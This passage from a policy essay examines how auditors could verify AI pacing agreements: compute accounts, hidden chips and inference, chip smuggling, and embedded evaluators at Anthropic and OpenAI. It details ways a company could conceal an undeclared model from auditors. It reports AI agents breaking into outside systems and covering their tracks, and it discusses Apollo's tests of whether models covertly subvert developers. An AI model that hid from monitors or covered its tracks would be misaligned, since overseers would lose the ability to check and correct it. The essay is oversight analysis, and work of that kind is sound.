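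This would take about 80 H100s, assuming only 10% utilisation because inference often uses chips less efficiently than training. That is 0.008% of the company's chips, or 1/750 of the 6% margin. Agents also need computing power to read text, but even ten times this estimate would be less than 0.1% of the chips. No plausible improvement in the accuracy of the totals would reveal the researchers. The auditor would have to find B through an entry in the log or a check on a particular machine.

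The account limits how widely the company can use B. If 4,000 employees each ran 100 agents at the same speed, they would need about 80,000 chips, which is more than the margin of error. Any experiments the agents launched would need additional chips. So a compute account with a 6% error could make it hard for a company to move most of its research to an undeclared model, but it could not rule out that one team was using one.

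In August, the AI Futures Project had suggested a simpler use for such an account. A temporary pause could require companies to use all their computing power for inference. An auditor would then have to check for one kind of forbidden work, but not measure how much of it was happening. Finding an unapproved model that did only inference would still be a separate problem.

### Checking a delay before internal use

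A compute account could also help to verify the waiting periods that Anthropic and Amodei have proposed. Suppose a company may not use model B for capabilities research for 60 days after training it. With Dean and Larsen's log, an auditor could proceed as follows:

1. Find B's training run among the R&D entries and note when it ended.
2. Search the internal inference entries for any use of B in the next 60 days.
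3. Follow the links from those entries to the research jobs that B launched, and check whether they fall under an exemption for safety or security work.
4. Pick some capabilities experiments at random and trace them back to the agents that started them, to see which models those agents were running on.
5. Check whether anyone used B's output to train another model. The field that records whether inference feeds into training is useful here.

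The first two steps could also expose the gap in Anthropic's 14-day promise, because research use of a checkpoint before training ended would overlap with the training job in the log.

The links work best when AI agents start the experiments. If a researcher asks B for an idea and then sets up the experiment by hand, no link connects the two entries. The log would still record that the researcher had used B, and perhaps B's answer.

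Lifland points out that an auditor has to look beyond the company's internal work. If B is already on sale, staff could use the public version for research and bring the results back, or they could use another company's model. To rule this out, the auditor has to be able to tell internal from external use and know that the account covers all the company's computers.

A delay is therefore harder to verify than a cap. A 15% cap is still mostly effective if one team has a few hundred unexplained chips, but that team could use those chips to break a delay that forbids any use of B. The fortnightly percentage in a public report would look the same whether or not it did, so the auditor needs the underlying log to check a delay.

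Reports every two weeks would also usually come too late to stop a breach of Anthropic's 14-day promise, but Amodei's longer wait would leave time for four to six reports.

### Confidential customers

Some customers pay for an AI service on condition that the company doesn't keep their questions or the answers. The industry calls this zero data retention. A hospital or law firm might have good reason to insist on it. In Dean and Larsen's log, the entry for such a request shows the account, the model and the amount of text, but includes no transcript.

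An auditor can tell from this that a customer used a lot of computing power, but not what it was used for. The customer might be analysing contracts, or doing AI research whose results end up with the developer. Pacing could make the problem worse, because the share of computing power that serves customers rises from 21% to 52% in Dean and Larsen's examples. If a third of that work were confidential, the auditor could not read roughly 17% of everything the company ran, nearly three times the 6% margin.

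Cankaya's system for recording network traffic would not solve this by itself, because it requires the company to produce the traffic later, and the company can't produce data it has promised to delete. A program could classify each request before the company deletes it, but the auditor would then have to check the program. Otherwise, customers would have to give up some confidentiality, or the agreement would have to treat work the auditor can't read as suspect when it exceeds a certain amount.

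A domestic law could override these contracts or set special terms for auditors. Rival companies could agree on such terms, but they might lose customers to a company outside the agreement. A foreign inspector would have the most trouble, because the confidential customers might include the host country's military.

### Safety work and capabilities work

Even an auditor with full access to the code and transcripts may struggle to separate safety work from capabilities work, since some research serves both. The distinction matters a lot for a company near its cap, because relabelling a project as safety work would let it do more capabilities work.

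Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, note that counting everything an AI company does as capabilities work would avoid the problem of defining it. That would be simple and hard to game. They prefer a narrower definition, partly because it lets companies use their remaining computing power for safety, and partly because giving the public access to AI spreads power and information.

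They accept that their boundary won't match every project's true effects. In doubtful cases, they would rather count harmless work as capabilities work than leave useful capabilities research uncounted. If even this approach proved too hard to apply, they would consider removing the exceptions for narrow safety work, narrow product development or both.

This approach makes cheating harder, but it also burdens honest companies. A safety team whose work also improves the model would have to compete with capabilities researchers for the same 15%. Anthropic's waiting period has the opposite problem. It exempts safety work, so a broad reading of "safety" would weaken it.

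Westover and Sheffield also treat activities that need little computing power as negligible. That makes sense if the aim is to slow down a whole company, because most of the relevant research uses a lot of computing power. This assumption doesn't help an auditor who wants to know whether 40 people are using model B on 80 chips.

### How much compute shares reveal about progress

Larsen and Dean roughly estimate that a 15% cap from January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion (AI improving itself faster and faster) by a year. They think this would most likely not be enough to prevent an AI takeover, and want governments to use the year to set up something more durable. The estimate assumes that cutting a company's research compute slows its progress by a fairly predictable amount, and there are several reasons to doubt that.

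One problem with capping research at a share of a company's computing power is that the research can grow as the total grows. If the total tripled in a year, 15% of it would equal 45% of the old total. After two years of such growth, the capped research could use more computing power than the whole company had at the start without ever exceeding the cap.

*Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* points out that as reaching a given level of capability gets cheaper, developers can also train better models for the same money. A report that lists the same percentage of computing power every two weeks doesn't show how much more the researchers are getting out of it.

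The relationship between computing power and capability may also be weak in the short run. According to ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?*, each step up in capability takes several times as much computing power as the last, so a company that gave up a large share of its computing power would fall behind less than one might expect. ChinaTalk uses this to argue that the United States could slow down and keep its lead over China. The same reasoning suggests that a cap on computing power would have to be strict to achieve much.

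Lifland's partial answer is that a cap on all AI research compute would slow software improvements as well as training runs, because researchers need computing power to test new algorithms. If a rule delayed only the training runs, software improvements would accumulate unused, and progress could jump when the runs resumed. This is a good reason to cap research as a whole, but it leaves open how much progress a cap at a given percentage would allow.

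The categories may also become outdated. The *Inference Scaling and AI Governance Technical Report* considers what would happen if companies used much more inference during training. The effects it describes range from a revival of pretraining to a form of self-improvement, in which a model uses extra computing power to produce better answers and its successor learns from them. Dean and Larsen partly allow for this by counting a model's practice attempts during training as internal inference, and also as capabilities work when they help improve a model.

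Some people doubt that anyone could tell whether pacing was working. The AI writer Nathan Lambert argued on a ChinaTalk podcast that nobody can measure the frontier, though he preferred "pacing" to "pause". Leicht (2026), in *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, complains that no one knows what pacing means or how to implement it, and warns that policymakers will adopt a flawed version if nobody develops a better one.

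Lifland would judge progress from capability measurements as well as compute. He considers these measurements necessary for some pacing proposals and highly desirable for all of them. A regulator could compare the compute reports with test results and tighten the cap if models kept improving too fast. But this would work only if the company submitted its strongest models for testing, including any that only its staff used.

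## Finding computers that were never declared

A compute account covers only the chips that a company or state has declared. If an undisclosed model runs on undeclared chips, someone has to trace those chips from the factories that made them or search for the places where they run.

### Where undeclared computers could be

A company could leave one of its own sites off the list, or rent chips from a cloud provider through a subsidiary the auditor has never heard of. It could have an investor or business partner run the model. It could also use a data centre abroad, where its home regulator can't send inspectors.

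| Route | For a company | For a state |
|---|---|---|
| An unlisted site | Risky, because builders, power companies and chip sellers all keep records | The most serious route, because the state can order all of them to keep quiet |
| Rented cloud capacity | Probably the easiest route | A way to use chips that it can't import |
| A partner's machines | Easy to arrange under an ordinary business contract | Easy, because the state can use any company on its territory |
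| Computers in another country | Outside the home regulator's reach | Possible if the host is outside the agreement or willing to help |

Five companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) held about 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. A regulator could learn a lot by making these five companies report who uses their chips. But Google and Meta also develop frontier models, so they would partly be reporting on themselves.

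The records are harder to get across borders. American export rules generally let Chinese customers rent chips that stay outside China. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* argues that the US government can't know how China uses this computing power without a "know your customer" scheme or something like it. Such a scheme would require cloud providers to establish who their customers really are, as banks do.

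### Three reports, and whether to track chips or search for sites

In their 2024 paper, Wasil and colleagues described ten ways to detect unauthorised training or data centres, grouped by whose cooperation they need. A government can use satellites, whistleblowers, energy monitoring, customs data and financial intelligence without the other side's permission. Inspections of data centres, chip factories and AI developers need the inspected country's consent. Chips that report their own location or misuse need chipmakers' cooperation. Wasil and colleagues expect each method to cover some of the others' gaps. They leave detecting unauthorised inference to future work, so the paper doesn't deal with staff quietly using model B.

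*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, a review from MIRI, recommends both tracking chips and searching for secret data centres, but puts tracking first. A state could probably hide a cluster of 5,000 chips, and a search would waste effort on the many data centres that contain no AI chips. Some of those run classified government networks, which no government wants foreigners to visit. Chips are easier to track because they come from a small number of factories. For domestic regulation, the review suggests that watching data centres may be enough.

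Baker and colleagues looked for methods that could each be sufficient for verification on their own. For undeclared computers, their candidates are tracking each chip throughout its life, building chips or servers that block unapproved work, and getting information from people through whistleblowing, interviews or spying. They rank satellite images, site inspections and financial audits as supplementary because a determined state could evade them even if inspectors used them well.

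| Report | Readiness | Detectable size |
|---|---|---|
| Wasil and colleagues | Governments already use customs data, financial intelligence and satellites for similar purposes; inspectors need agreed standards; chip-based methods need more research | "Large-scale", with no number |
| *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* | A chip register in under a year; secure location checks on chips in at least two | Site searches may work above about 50,000 chips |
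| Baker and colleagues | Whistleblower programmes soonest; chip-based methods after substantial research | Thousands of chips running for several months |

The MIRI estimates date from November 2024 and assume strong political support. Support has grown since then but is still far short of what a chip register would need.

### Following chips from the factory

Fewer than 20 factories make the most advanced AI chips, according to the MIRI review. Inspectors could count the chips as they leave and record who buys them. They could also estimate a factory's maximum output from its floor area and its number of lithography machines, which print circuits onto silicon. Baker and colleagues propose that inspectors then check the location and owner of a random sample of chips, from manufacture to destruction.

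This method works at any distance from the final user, and it would reveal a large hidden cluster even if nobody knew where the cluster was. If a company bought 120,000 chips and declared 100,000, the seller's invoices would show the difference. A domestic regulator could demand those invoices now. Rival companies could have a neutral accountant compare them with each company's declaration, so that no company saw a competitor's purchases.

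The weakest point is the chips that owners bought before anyone kept a register. They are a shrinking share of the total, because the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown by a factor of about 2.5 per year since 2024, according to Epoch AI. If that continued, today's chips would make up roughly 40% of the world's AI computing power in a year and 16% in two years. But the old chips would still work, and someone who wanted to hide model B would choose them.

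A country that makes its own chips can also avoid export records, though this is a limited problem for now. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will produce less than 4% as much AI computing power as Nvidia in 2026, mainly because Huawei lacks high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that AI chips need. Inspectors inside Chinese factories could supply the missing records, but only if China agreed to admit them.

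### What chip smuggling shows about tracking

The United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022, so the scale of smuggling gives some idea of how well governments can track chips that people want to hide. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had moved computing power equal to 660,000 H100s into China by the end of 2025, with a 90% interval from 290,000 to 1.6 million. The central estimate is about 3% of the world's stock and roughly a third of China's.

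Indictments and news reports account for almost 300,000 of these H100-equivalents, though courts have not yet ruled on most of the allegations. To estimate how much smuggling went unnoticed, the report assumes that about a quarter of diverted chips are detected, with a range of 10% to 80%. It bases this partly on detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud. Because the estimate assumes a detection rate, it can't be used as evidence of how well detection works.

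A separate calculation multiplies the number of sellers on the Chinese black market by the amount each one sells. It gives a median of 700,000, compared with 530,000 for the calculation based on diverted shipments. This agreement makes the general scale more believable. CNAS (2025), a report from the think tank Center for a New American Security, found 132 listings for restricted chips on three Chinese websites. The listings imply a stock of around 100,000 H100s in December 2024, though the report calls the data patchy and probably unreliable.

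Two cases make up most of the alleged total. In one, American prosecutors accuse employees of the server maker Supermicro of diverting $2.5 billion worth of Nvidia hardware through a front company. In the other, according to Bloomberg reporting cited by Epoch AI, the Singapore cloud company Megaspeed had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, but Nvidia counted the equivalent of only about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. The gap of roughly 50,000 may have an innocent explanation, but the comparison that revealed it is the one an inspector would make under a chip register.

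Customs records give a similar clue. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. Epoch AI considers the gap consistent with more than $3 billion of smuggled chips. It published this in September 2026, at least eight months after the trade. In the Supermicro case, the public indictment also came long after a government hold on shipments to the front company. An auditor who got evidence this late could punish a breach but probably couldn't prevent the work.

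These results come from a weak system in which nobody kept a register of chips, and selling restricted chips is legal inside China. If China joined an agreement and enforced it, smugglers would face police in China as well as in the exporting country. But a Chinese government that wanted to break the agreement could help the smugglers.

Even a very good register would omit enough chips for a small project. If 660,000 H100-equivalents are 3% of the world's stock, the total at the end of 2025 was about 22 million. A register that included 99.9% of them would still omit 22,000, enough for four clusters of 5,000 chips.

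### Location checks on chips

Servers could also check roughly where chips are. A server at a known location sends the chip a message, the chip signs a reply with its secret key, and the server measures how long the reply takes to arrive. Signals in optical fibre cover about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so if the reply arrives within 10 milliseconds, the chip can be at most 1,000 kilometres away. Its owner can delay the reply to make the chip seem farther away, but can't make the signal travel faster. Using several servers in different cities can narrow down the area.

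The check fails if the owner extracts the chip's secret key, because another machine in the declared building can then answer while the real chip works elsewhere. Nvidia's H100 already has such a key, but according to the MIRI review, current chips probably could not resist the most capable states. The review suggested putting the AI chip and a separate security processor together in a tamper-proof enclosure, which would take perhaps one to two years to develop and another year to produce and fit. Fitting it would require physical access to every existing chip, so chips that an owner has already hidden would never get one.

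A location check doesn't show what the chip is running. It also produces false alarms when a compliant company's chips break or lose their connection, so inspectors would have to decide how many unresponsive chips to tolerate.

With a stronger version, the verifier would hardly need to know where a chip was. The chip would slow down or stop unless it regularly received a new licence, which the verifier would issue only after seeing evidence of permitted use, so an undeclared cluster would soon become useless. But whoever issued the licences could shut down another country's computers, so Baker and colleagues mention requiring several parties to approve any shutdown. A domestic regulator might introduce licences by law, but the United States and China would each have to trust a device that could disable their own industry.

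### Satellites and heat

Commercial satellites can show objects less than a metre across, including the cooling equipment on a data centre's roof, and infrared cameras can detect the building's waste heat. Wasil and colleagues found infrared especially promising because heat is difficult to hide, but they noted that a state could still hide it, for example by building underground and pumping the heat into a large body of water.

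Outsiders can use public images to survey data centers. Epoch AI's *AI Data Centers* covered 75 sites in August 2026 and estimated the power capacity and computing power of each. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery*, which draws on that project, recommends satellite images as one of several methods for monitoring future agreements. Satellite images provide evidence that doesn't depend on what companies publish.

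These surveys are better evidence that observers can measure a known site than that they can find a secret one. Epoch AI discovers data centres through sources such as company announcements, news reports, databases and social media, then studies images and building permits. 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters* quotes one assessment that 110,000 chips were operating at a site, based partly on turbines that looked connected and partly on Elon Musk's tweets, a source that would be missing if the company were hiding the site.

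Coverage is also incomplete. In November 2025, Epoch AI's map included about 15% of the AI computing power that chipmakers had delivered worldwide, and it has grown since. Globaia's *The Build-out*, a website that uses the same data, lists only three Chinese sites out of 86 and attributes this to the limits of open sources. Epoch AI has estimated the capacity of Huawei's data centre in Inner Mongolia, so outsiders can assess a Chinese site once they know about it. Governments have better satellites and more analysts, but even their images show only the outside of a building and can't reveal which model the chips inside are running.

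### Electricity and cooling

A cluster of 5,000 H100s needs about 6 megawatts, roughly as much as 5,500 American homes. According to the MIRI review, this is too little to reveal a secret site. Around 500 data centres worldwide already had a capacity above 10 megawatts by one 2023 estimate, and most of the electricity that data centres used went to work other than AI. A state could put a few thousand chips in an existing building without changing the building's power supply much, or it could use its own generators. A single American naval reactor produces tens to low hundreds of megawatts, and the United States has at least 100 of them.

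The signal is also getting weaker because chips deliver about 1.6 times as much computing per watt each year. Work that takes 6 megawatts today might take about 2.3 in two years. Some new chips need liquid cooling, which could stand out, but others can be cooled with air.

Electricity records are more useful for a large site whose owner claims it does something else. An inspector who knows how much power enters a building can estimate how much computing is possible there. Wasil and colleagues consider this method plausible but unproven, and suitable only for detecting large violations. They add that a cheat could put the data centre inside a power plant, where the public grid's meter would not record its electricity use.

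### Payments, inspections and intelligence

Banks already report suspicious payments to governments. They could also flag large purchases of AI chips and compare them with customs records. At $30,000 each, for example, 5,000 H100s cost $150 million. But a buyer could split the purchase among shell companies, and many legitimate purchases would look much the same. The method works best for a domestic regulator, which can also read the company's accounts, and works badly against a state that controls the banks.

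Inspectors can establish whether chips are in a particular building and compare their serial numbers with a register, but they first need some other method to find the building. Wasil and colleagues suggest challenge inspections, in which one country can demand a visit to another at short notice. The treaty banning chemical weapons already allows these. Short notice matters because workers can disconnect a few servers in an afternoon. Baker and colleagues would also have inspectors visit data centres during construction, as nuclear inspectors do with reactors, to check that the design has no hidden rooms.

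A regulator with a tip could get a warrant to search a company's warehouse. Companies that made an agreement among themselves could search each other's property only if their contract allowed it, and even then they couldn't enter a building that belonged to a company's outside partner.

Intelligence agencies can search for undeclared computers without permission, by recruiting people, intercepting messages and breaking into networks. They can look for a site's builders and suppliers as well as its chips. Baker and colleagues note that the IAEA has often learned of nuclear violations from national agencies rather than from its own work. But an agency may be unwilling to show its evidence because that could expose a source, and other parties then have to decide whether to believe the agency. Countries without strong agencies would depend on countries that have them, and a company can't lawfully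 spy on its rivals.

### Visible effects of using a model

Some uses of a hidden model would be noticeable. A wave of disinformation or cyberattacks might be traceable, and a sudden run of scientific results might make people ask how a lab had produced them. Baker and colleagues warn that such effects may appear only after the model has caused harm or given its owner an unfair advantage. They could take even longer to appear if a violator used the model only inside one organisation, for instance to do AI research.

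If a company's researchers used an undisclosed model to improve a public one, outsiders would see only how well the public model performed. They might suspect undeclared computers if it performed much better than the company's declared computing power seemed to allow, but a new training method would produce the same result. At best, such a gap would give a regulator a reason to look more closely.

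### Why hidden inference is harder to find than hidden training

The chance of finding hidden computers depends largely on how many there are. The table assumes H100s at the power and price given above. Its first row is based on the forty researchers from the compute account, who keep 400 AI agents running around the clock.

| Hidden activity | Chips | Power | Cost of the chips |
|---|---|---|---|
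| Forty researchers using model B | 80 | 0.1 megawatts | $2.4 million |
| A cluster that a state could probably hide | 5,000 | 6 megawatts | $150 million |
| A cluster that a site search might find | 50,000 | 60 megawatts | $1.5 billion |
| A very large training run | 100,000 | 120 megawatts | $3 billion |

Eighty chips fit in ten ordinary AI servers. They would use about as much power as 90 homes, and a frontier company could hide their cost among its other expenses. Satellites would not detect them. A chip register could in principle, but Baker and colleagues suggest that users of small quantities could be exempt. They limited their scheme to large projects partly to avoid intruding on ordinary businesses and consumers.

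A large training run is much easier to find if it happens in one place, but developers are increasingly able to spread training over several sites. Google trained its first Gemini models across more than one data centre, and researchers have found ways to reduce the data that sites need to exchange. The MIRI review gives the example of splitting 100,000 chips among 20 sites of 5,000 each. Its illustrative figure for the added cost is 30%, which a government could easily afford.

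At the 40% utilisation assumed for the compute account, those 20 sites could perform 10^26 operations, the threshold in the American state laws, in about a month. If splitting the work made it 30% slower, they would need a little over five weeks. Each site would use only 6 megawatts, so a search for large buildings would miss the run. Inspectors with a chip register could still look for the 100,000 chips, wherever they were. It would also be hard to keep the people who built and ran 20 sites quiet.

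Inference is even easier to spread out. Separate copies of a model don't have to communicate, so the researchers' servers could be in several offices in different countries.

Better algorithms make hidden training easier every year. The MIRI review cites an estimate that the computing needed to reach a given level of capability falls by a factor of about three per year. At that rate, a model that takes 50,000 chips to train today would take about 5,600 in two years. A state could probably hide that many chips from a site search that might have found 50,000. If an agreement relied on finding large sites, its threshold would have to keep falling and inspectors would have to search more buildings.

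A company that wanted to hide its use of B might not need any hidden training. It could train B on declared machines, or before the agreement began, and then copy the weights to a few undeclared servers. A trillion weights at one byte each take up a terabyte, which fits on a portable drive. The MIRI review therefore suggests keeping the weights of powerful models in a few guarded buildings and monitoring those closely. According to the review, this may be the only chance to monitor inference. The guards would have to stop the owner as well as thieves. A domestic law could require that, but security strong enough to resist the best-equipped states could take many years to build.

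### How much a small hidden system could achieve

The best counterargument is that 80 hidden chips may not matter. Suppose a company has 2,000 researchers and secretly gives 40 of them model B, which makes them work 1.5 times as fast. The company then does only 1% more research. To test their ideas at full scale, these researchers would need the company's main clusters, where the compute account should record their experiments. Secrecy would also slow them down, because they couldn't discuss their work freely with colleagues. To gain a large lead, the company would have to involve many more people and chips, which would make it much more likely to get caught.

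AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* argues that inspectors with broad access to records, buildings and staff could make it extremely hard to hide an unapproved training run. That seems plausible for big runs, and making large violations difficult would be enough for a pacing agreement, since its purpose is to slow whole companies down.

The reply is weaker when the hidden team produces ideas. If one of the forty researchers uses B to find a better training method, the company can apply it on all its declared chips, and the work will look like an ordinary experiment in the log. The gain then depends on how good the idea is, and little on how many chips produced it. Nobody has good evidence on how often this would happen. Much AI research needs large experiments, which supports the reply, but a stronger model might be especially good at choosing which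 experiments to run.

It also doesn't help with promises that forbid even small-scale use, such as Anthropic's 14-day promise. Baker and colleagues concede that a frontier model may be dangerous even when run at small scale. For example, four hundred agents wouldn't need many chips, and they could spend months looking for ways into other organisations' computers.

Some hidden systems could be large. By the end of 2025, smugglers may have brought roughly as much computing power into China as xAI had. Most of it probably went to ordinary businesses and is scattered among many owners. But a government that collected a tenth of the total would have the equivalent of 66,000 H100s, more than enough to train a model like GPT-4 in two weeks.

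## Evaluators and whistleblowers inside the company

Satellites can't find ten servers in an office, but the forty researchers who use model B on those servers know it exists, and so do the engineers who keep it running. An evaluator who works in the building can talk to these people, read their messages and look through records unrelated to testing model A.

Evaluators' access to unreleased models has already changed at least one important finding. METR's recent study of Anthropic included the company's unreleased models. According to thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, including them defeats the argument that the pace of progress had hardly changed apart from one jump. Someone who looked only at the public models could still make that argument.

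An insider can also learn what a company plans to do. Someone has to reserve chips in advance for a large training run, so the run appears in schedules before there is any model to test. An insider can also compare the paperwork with what people do. If the company promises in its safety framework that staff use a model only with its misuse filters on, an evaluator can sit next to a researcher and check.

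### How to look for an unlisted model

Suppose a company with 2,000 researchers gives its evaluators a signed list of every model that staff can use. The list leaves out model B, which forty researchers use under the code name "heron". No evaluator appears to have published a procedure for this situation, but one could work like this:

1. Export the access lists from the company's login system, which record the accounts that may use each model, and compare the model names with the signed list. If B is in the system, "heron" turns up with forty accounts.
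2. Search the usage logs for requests to models that aren't on the list. This can reveal B even if someone deleted its access list before the evaluator arrived.
3. Compare each team's computing budget with the models it says it runs, and read the requests for chips for the next few months.
4. Pick researchers at random and interview them without a manager present. Ask which models they used last week, and whether anyone has told them not to mention one.
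5. Ask for an account on "heron" and for a hash of its weights. If the hash matches model A's, "heron" is only another name for a model that evaluators have tested.

The budget check is weak at detecting small projects, since the forty researchers' 80 chips would cost only about $2.1 million a year at $3 per chip-hour. It is much better at detecting a planned training run.

A company that was hiding B carefully would keep it off the main login system, so the evaluator would depend on the interviews. An evaluator who interviewed 30 of the 2,000 researchers would have about a 45% chance of including at least one of the forty who use B. With 100 interviews, the chance would be 87%. If half of B's users were willing to lie about it, the chance of interviewing at least one who wasn't would be 64%.

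A commenter on the forum post *AI companies aren't really using external evaluators* proposed a simpler rule that would require a company to give at least one person at METR access to any model that at least ten people at the company can use. The company couldn't avoid this rule by arguing that B isn't "deployed", and the evaluator could check compliance by counting accounts. But the rule wouldn't cover models that fewer than ten people can use.

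### Anthropic's arrangement with METR

METR has worked with the AI companies for years, mostly with much less access. In an earlier post, *Clarifying METR's auditing role*, it described this work as pilots of informal evaluation procedures and said it had no formal arrangements yet.

On 15 October 2026, Anthropic announced that it had given six METR employees company hardware, office space and access to internal systems. Reuters reports that they have roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. Anthropic's staff may share information with the six as they would with a colleague who works on alignment risk, according to Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026). The exceptions are customer data, legally privileged information and model architecture.

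Anthropic is setting up three tiers of outside evaluators:

| Tier | Access | Publication | Evaluators named so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Narrow investigations | Needs Anthropic's approval | SecureBio |
| 2 | More information | Needs no approval, but Anthropic can redact | None |
| 3 | Close to an employee's | Similar to tier 2 | METR |

Anthropic can't veto what METR publishes about Anthropic's risks, incidents and practices. It can require redactions only in narrow categories it defined in advance, and METR can say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified.

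The exceptions are reasonable, but they could hinder a search for model B. If a company gave B to one favoured customer, the evidence might count as customer data. If its managers asked a lawyer whether they had to declare B, the answer would be privileged. The limit on architecture matters less, because an evaluator can learn that a model exists without knowing how it works. Anthropic is worried about architectural details leaking, because the evaluators may also work for other companies. According to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*, it says it will generally try to share such details after an internal review if the stakes justify it.

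The day before the announcement, METR had proposed that developers allow private interviews with staff, publish assessments promptly and disclose redactions and limits on access. The terms Reuters describes cover these disclosures, but they do not guarantee private interviews or set a deadline for publication. Anthropic's encouragement to share information may still make private conversations easy in practice.

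### OpenAI's four pilots

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised in September to match Anthropic's commitment to give evaluators employee-level access. On 16 November, OpenAI signed agreements with four outside groups. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, by thezvi, describes their terms.

| Group | What it will examine | Main terms |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could covertly work against their developers, and whether anyone would notice | Six people for four months, two public reports |
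| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | METR sets its own priorities, but within that one run |
| Transluce, a nonprofit AI lab | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests | Six weeks, and no public results about internal-only models |
| Goodfire, which studies the inner workings of models | Training runs, to help monitor and debug them | Mainly advises OpenAI's own researchers, but will also publish |

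OpenAI will provide whatever each assessment needs, which may include checkpoints, source code, training data and monitoring records. The initial assessments focus on training and internal use, so they examine things that a pre-release test misses.

But the evaluators have much less access than an employee does. They can't read OpenAI's Slack, where staff discuss their work, and OpenAI limits who they may talk to. thezvi also points out that none of the four projects checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments.

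UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*, which relays a TechCrunch report, says that Apollo's access covers only agreed claims, particular models and particular periods, and that OpenAI selects the employees Apollo may speak to, though Apollo can suggest names. An evaluator in this position could do a thorough job and never come across model B. It could not interview employees at random, which is the best method for finding a carefully hidden model.

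Suppose an engineer mentioned B to Apollo anyway. Apollo may not publish anything based on conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refused to confirm it, Apollo could say that OpenAI had refused and explain how this limited its conclusions. Readers might then guess that something was missing, but they wouldn't know what it was.

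OpenAI describes these agreements as a first phase, so later ones may be broader. But Mikita Balesni, a safety researcher whom OpenAI dismissed around the beginning of October, recalls hearing outside auditors negotiate with the company over small improvements in access. He says he asked his colleagues why this was necessary when Altman had already promised employee-like access, and nobody had a good answer.

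### Apollo's claims, and what "never" requires

Apollo will try to verify or falsify four claims about OpenAI's models. "Subversion" here means covertly working against the developers' intentions.

1. Training did not give the models an incentive for subversion.
2. Strong tests, including deliberate attempts to provoke subversion, do not bring it out.
3. The models have not attempted subversion during internal use.
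4. If a model did reason about subversion, the reasoning would be detectable.

OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) describes third-party assessments as a way to confirm the company's safety claims or add evidence for them. Apollo's method gives equal weight to disproving them. It also makes the result easier to judge, because readers know beforehand what would count against each claim.

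Apollo Research needs more than the finished model to assess the claim about training. It has argued that tests of the final checkpoint can't rule out scheming, and that outsiders should study whole training runs, including intermediate checkpoints, the behaviour that training rewarded and how the developer responded to warning signs. They would then see many checkpoints that a release test leaves out, including the July checkpoint that the forty researchers were using in an earlier example.

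The claim about internal use is the hardest to verify. One documented subversion attempt would disprove it, but to show that no model ever made one, Apollo would need a complete list of the models staff used and a complete record of every session, and it would have to recognise any attempt in those records.

Suppose Apollo reads 10,000 sessions chosen at random and finds no attempts. It can then be 95% confident that fewer than about three sessions in 10,000 contain one. If staff ran 100 million sessions that year, as many as 30,000 could still contain an attempt. This upper limit applies only to logged sessions of models Apollo knows about.

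Anthropic's August risk report disclosed an eleven-month gap in its classifier coverage that the company had not noticed earlier, according to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). Anyone at Anthropic who said during those months that the classifiers covered everything would have been wrong, though probably sincere.

Anthropic's July count of three real-world break-ins was also incomplete. The company later disclosed a fourth, which an early checkpoint of Claude Opus 4.6 had carried out in January, according to SC Media's *Anthropic finds 4th real-world attack by Claude agent, details models’ ‘biased reasoning’*. Anthropic has agreed to let METR investigate all four.

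Monitoring tools can also miss things. An employee of METR and one of Redwood Research spent three weeks trying to defeat OpenAI's system for monitoring its internal agents and found new vulnerabilities, according to METR's *Updates*. The agents may also interfere with the evidence. A security firm reported in October that OpenAI's agents had covered their tracks after getting into government websites, according to AFP's *OpenAI says three employees fired for mishandling ‘sensitive’ info*.

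A narrower claim would be easier to support, for example that reviewers found no attempts in a sample of logged sessions with two named models between March and June. Apollo has promised to set out its limitations, including any questions it couldn't assess.

None of Apollo's four claims is about whether OpenAI has told it about every model. It would make sense to add a fifth: "Staff use no models except those on this list." This is another claim that something never happens, so it has the same weakness. But the evaluator can look for a counterexample in the access lists and usage logs, and "heron" would be enough to disprove it.

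### What evaluators have published

METR has published several findings about Anthropic since the October announcement. On 20 October it reviewed the misalignment chapter of the company's August risk report. According to thezvi's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, METR questioned the method but agreed that the risk was low. On 5 November METR reviewed the chapter on automated research, and the same month it published a study of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own work.

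The study gives some idea of how candid an evaluator with deep access can be. After reading it, Ajeya Cotra of METR wrote publicly that Anthropic seemed to have crossed the "dramatic acceleration" threshold in its own safety policy. But Anthropic redacted parts of the study, including the analysis of what might slow the acceleration.

An earlier project, a pilot assessment of risks from AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, had less to redact. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) states that, apart from the omissions it notes, the companies held back nothing important to its conclusions. The two projects addressed different questions, so the comparison is rough. But an evaluator who sees more will usually see more secrets, and may reach stronger conclusions that outsiders can't check.

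One remedy is to have the evaluator judge whether the redactions are justified. When METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's report on the sabotage risk from Claude Opus 4.6, it read the unredacted version and assessed the company's redactions against four criteria. Readers still didn't see the redacted text, but they had a second opinion on whether Anthropic was right to remove it.

According to METR's summaries, none of these projects set out to check whether a company's list of models was complete. Apollo's pilot is due to last four months, so it would run until at least mid-March 2027.

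### Can the evaluators be independent?

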